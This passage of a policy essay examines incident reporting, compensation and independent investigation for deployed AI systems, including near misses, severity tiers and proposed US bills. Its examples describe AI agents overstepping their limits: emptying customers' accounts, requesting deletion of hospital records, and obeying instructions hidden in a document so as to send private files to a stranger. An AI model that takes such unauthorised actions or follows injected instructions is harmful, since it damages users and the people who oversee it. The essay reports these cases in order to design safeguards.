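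Members of a mutual would pay for one another's disasters, so each would benefit from warning the rest about a dangerous fault. That would reduce the informational externality, at least among members. But insurers don't reliably favour openness. Trout acknowledges that they have sometimes encouraged policyholders to hide information, and the cyber insurers who sent their customers straight to a law firm contributed to the shortage of written reports.

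### When the lesson comes too late

If each repeat would do as much harm as the first failure, a lesson prevents more harm than the first failure did when it prevents more than one repeat. In the example, it prevents 60% of five repeats, or three. The one-repeat threshold is the same whether each failure does $10 million or $10 billion of harm.

Very large failures usually offer fewer lessons. People would hear about a disaster even without a reporting rule, so the rule adds less, and after the worst disasters there may be no chance to apply what was learned. Irreversible harm has a similar effect even when it is less dramatic. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once language models are in use in secondary schools, it may be impossible to withdraw them even after it becomes clear that they harm students' learning, in which case the lesson would not stop the harm.

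Acemoglu and Lensman add that AI disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media platforms. They show that sector-specific taxes could correct this kind of mismatch between profit and harm, whereas a single economy-wide tax generally could not. A government that wanted to learn from early use could tax it lightly where mistakes do little harm and heavily where they are permanent.

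An incident report may come too late when companies use copies of the same model, because the copies can all fail at once. Tran notes that errors in a base model spread across the many applications built on it. In the example, the failures came a month apart, so the last three companies had time to make repairs. If all six companies had built their agents on one model and a fraudster had attacked them all on the same night, the harm would have been $60 million and the report would have prevented none of it.

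People who favour learning by use can reply that shared models also make repairs easier. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can fix it for every customer at once, which no aircraft manufacturer could do. This is a good answer when failures happen one at a time and the developer notices the first. It doesn't help with downloaded models, because the developer can't make users install the repair.

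A lesson is also worth less when models are replaced often. If the companies in the example were going to retire the faulty model after two months, the last three repeats would never have happened and the report would prevent nothing. But Tran warns that retraining can turn a rare failure into a common one. A company may decide not to report a fault because it is unlikely, then release an update that makes it likely.

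The usual reply is that waiting doesn't solve this, because laboratory results on an old model go out of date just as quickly. Some lessons also outlast any one model, such as OpenAI's discovery of impossible tasks in its hacking test. A report that explains how the developer tested a model and what permissions it gave an agent therefore tends to stay useful longer than one that describes only the model's behaviour.

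Supporters of early use can reply to the concern about irreversible harm that small trials limit the damage, and that Acemoglu and Lensman assumed learning does not depend on use "mostly for simplicity". But the faster a fault spreads and the harder it is to undo, the smaller the trial must be, and a global release to hundreds of millions of people is hard to call a trial.

### The people who never agreed to the test

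Weighing a failure's lessons against its harm treats the people who gain and the people who lose as if they were the same. A family may lose its savings because of an AI agent without ever having used one, and making other families safer does not compensate it for that loss.

People harmed by delay didn't agree to it either. A cautious regulator might keep a diagnostic system off the market for two years, during which some patients die of illnesses it would have caught. This is probably the best answer supporters of early use have, and it can be a sound reason to release the system, but it doesn't justify refusing compensation to the patients whom the system misdiagnoses.

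Compensating people for harm doesn't mean they consented to the risk. Money can largely make up for a stolen payment but not for a death, so a promise to pay doesn't settle whether a company may expose strangers to a serious physical risk. A trial is easier to justify if the people at risk are informed volunteers, or if it can only cause losses that someone has already set aside money to cover.

The unfairness can be worse when the developer and the person harmed are in different countries. Tran recalls an Australian mayor who considered suing OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely linked him to a foreign bribery scandal. The claim never went ahead, but it raised the question of which country's courts and laws would apply. In another of Tran's examples, a company in Southeast Asia builds a medical chatbot on an American developer's open model, and the chatbot gives a patient false information.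 The patient may have a claim against the local company, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled. The patient could receive no compensation while the developer uses the failure to improve a product it sells mainly to other people.

### Near misses and ordinary errors

A near miss leaves no victims to compensate. Suppose an employee had stopped the faulty agent in the example just before it cost any customers money. Without the lesson, the same five failures would still happen elsewhere, so the lesson would still be worth $30 million. Because the company would owe no compensation, a modest fine for concealment could be enough to make reporting cheaper, provided the company didn't lose many customers by reporting.

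There are also far more near misses to learn from. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82 per cent of reported safety incidents did no harm, 18 per cent did minor or temporary harm, and fewer than 1 per cent did major harm. Another estimate put near misses at up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Researchers broadly agree that people who report their own near misses should not face punishment.

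It is harder to say what counts as an incident with AI systems. A popular chatbot may give thousands of wrong answers in a day, and a regulator has no use for a report on each. Wei and Heim separate flaws in a system from the events they lead to. A model's tendency to obey instructions hidden in a document is a flaw. Giving the model access to someone's email exposes that flaw to the outside world. A near miss occurs if a malicious message then makes the model start sending private files to a stranger, but something stops it.

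One way to separate near misses from ordinary errors is to ask what would have happened if the agent had carried on, and what stopped it. A misspelled name in a letter would have led to nothing serious. An agent that asks to delete a hospital's records and is refused by a permission check has come closer to harm, but the safeguard worked. If the check approved the request and the deletion failed only because the server was down, the hospital was lucky, and other hospitals should hear about it.

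Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 errors in three months. Only 100 could have caused serious harm. Permission checks stopped 95 of those, and luck or an alert employee stopped the other five. The company could write a full report on each of the five and give the regulator a count of the 95. If that count rose to 500 in the next three months, the regulator would know that the company had come to depend heavily on one safeguard.

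Companies will exploit vague wording. Wei and Heim describe carmakers that told American regulators that defects in their cars were unrelated to safety, including one that later recalled cars for the same defects. Some states' data breach laws exempted encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when the thief had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 per cent in states that closed the loophole. If an AI rule exempted every error that a safeguard had stopped, a company could count an alert employee as a safeguard.

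### Rules for different levels of severity

It is hard to protect reporters, compensate victims and investigate disasters under a single rule, so several proposals combine different kinds of reporting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends compulsory reports from companies, voluntary reports of incidents the compulsory rule doesn't cover, a simple way for the public to report, and an independent agency to investigate significant incidents. The table sets out one such combination for deployed frontier AI.

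| Event | What the rule would require | Who would support it | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near miss | A full report on the closest calls and a count of the rest, with no penalty for reporting | Those who want to protect reporters, and those who favour learning by use | Supporters of full liability would say that later victims may need the report as evidence |
| Harm to others | A prompt report, notice to the victims and full compensation, with a fine for concealment | Supporters of full liability and of compulsory reporting | Those who favour learning by use would say that the cost may prevent worthwhile trials |
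| Grave event | Preserved records and an independent investigation, with insurance for losses the company can't pay | Mainly supporters of compulsory reporting | Those who want to protect reporters would fear that lawyers will use the findings |

#### Protected reports of near misses

Near-miss reports could go to a body with no power to punish, as pilots' reports go to NASA. But when the Federal Railroad Administration set up a similar programme for American railways, also run by NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined, according to figures that Wei and Heim cite. Some later left because they thought it did little good. Supporters of compulsory reporting would conclude that frontier developers should have to take part. There are so few of these developers that even two or three refusals would leave a large gap.

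Supporters of full liability have another objection that is harder to answer. Suppose a company reports in March that its agent nearly emptied a customer's account, but does nothing about it, and in June the agent empties a customer's account. The March report is the best evidence that the company knew about the problem. The rule could let the June victim use the report if the company had already had reasonable time to fix the problem. That would also give the company a deadline, although a cautious lawyer might still advise against writing the report.

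#### Compulsory reports and compensation

When an AI system has hurt someone, the company would report to a regulator that can check the facts and impose a fine. Wei and Heim think reporting in stages may suit serious incidents, with a short notice soon after discovery and an explanation of the cause later. PYMNTS reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act, a House bill, would give developers seven days to report dangerous activity after discovering it. The Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts, so the industry would have some influence over what it must disclose.

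The duty would have to apply to more than model developers. Wei and Heim cite a European Commission poll in which 81 per cent of consumers who had a problem with a product told the shop or service provider, 26 per cent told the manufacturer and 10 per cent told a public authority. A person hurt by an AI service will probably complain to the company that sold it, which may have built it on someone else's model. Unless that company passes the complaint on, the developer may never learn of the fault.

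People who favour learning by use would accept the report but might resist full compensation, because a small company could abandon a useful product if it had to pay for every early mistake. A public subsidy or fund could address that concern and still compensate victims. People who want to protect those who report incidents would predict very short reports, because an injured person can use them in court. Requiring the company to disclose the logs and notify the victims would limit what it gains from a short report, but would not make its engineers more candid about the cause.

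#### Independent investigation of grave events

Two bills in Congress would each create an investigating board. The ROOT CAUSE Act, introduced in the House on 18 November 2026, would put a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside the federal cybersecurity agency. Its members would vote on whether to open an investigation, and its reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*. Senator Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, has proposed an independent five-member board that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings. It would also run a voluntary, anonymised system for reporting near misses, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

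Both boards would mainly investigate cyber incidents. A breach like the one at Hugging Face might qualify, but a chatbot encouraging several teenagers to harm themselves probably would not. METR's restricted access to OpenAI shows why the power to demand evidence matters, since an investigator who depends on the company's permission may have to leave out the earlier warnings.

Supporters of full liability would want victims to have the board's factual findings, as families have after an air crash, and some would add punitive damages of the kind Weil proposes. Those who favour learning by use would worry that a long investigation might keep a useful system out of service, or that legislators might write rules for the whole industry after one unusual disaster. The board could reduce the first problem by publishing urgent safety advice before it finished its investigation.

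GovAI would also have independent investigators examine serious near misses. If an engineer stops an agent a minute before it shuts down a power grid, there is nobody to compensate, but the case for investigating is nearly as strong as if the power had gone out. Who investigates would then depend on how dangerous the incident was rather than on the actual harm, which would determine who gets paid.

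Somebody has to decide which rule applies, and a company will usually prefer the mildest. One possible model is the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which Wei and Heim describe as a single point of contact that receives reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea, and passes each to the right agency. An AI reporting office could do the same. But a company might report what it believed was a near miss, then learn that a customer had lost money, which would turn its protected report into a compulsory one. To encourage such companies to report, the office could let them keep their protection from fines but still require them to compensate the customer.

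Congress may find it hard to pass all of this together, because liability, reporting and cyber investigations tend to fall to different committees. Lau and colleagues relay a Semafor report that some incoming House committee leaders are lobbying against a special AI panel in order to protect their jurisdictions. Lau and colleagues think the states may move faster. A state could require reports and compensation within its borders, but would find it harder to investigate a failure whose victims, servers and developer were in three different countries.
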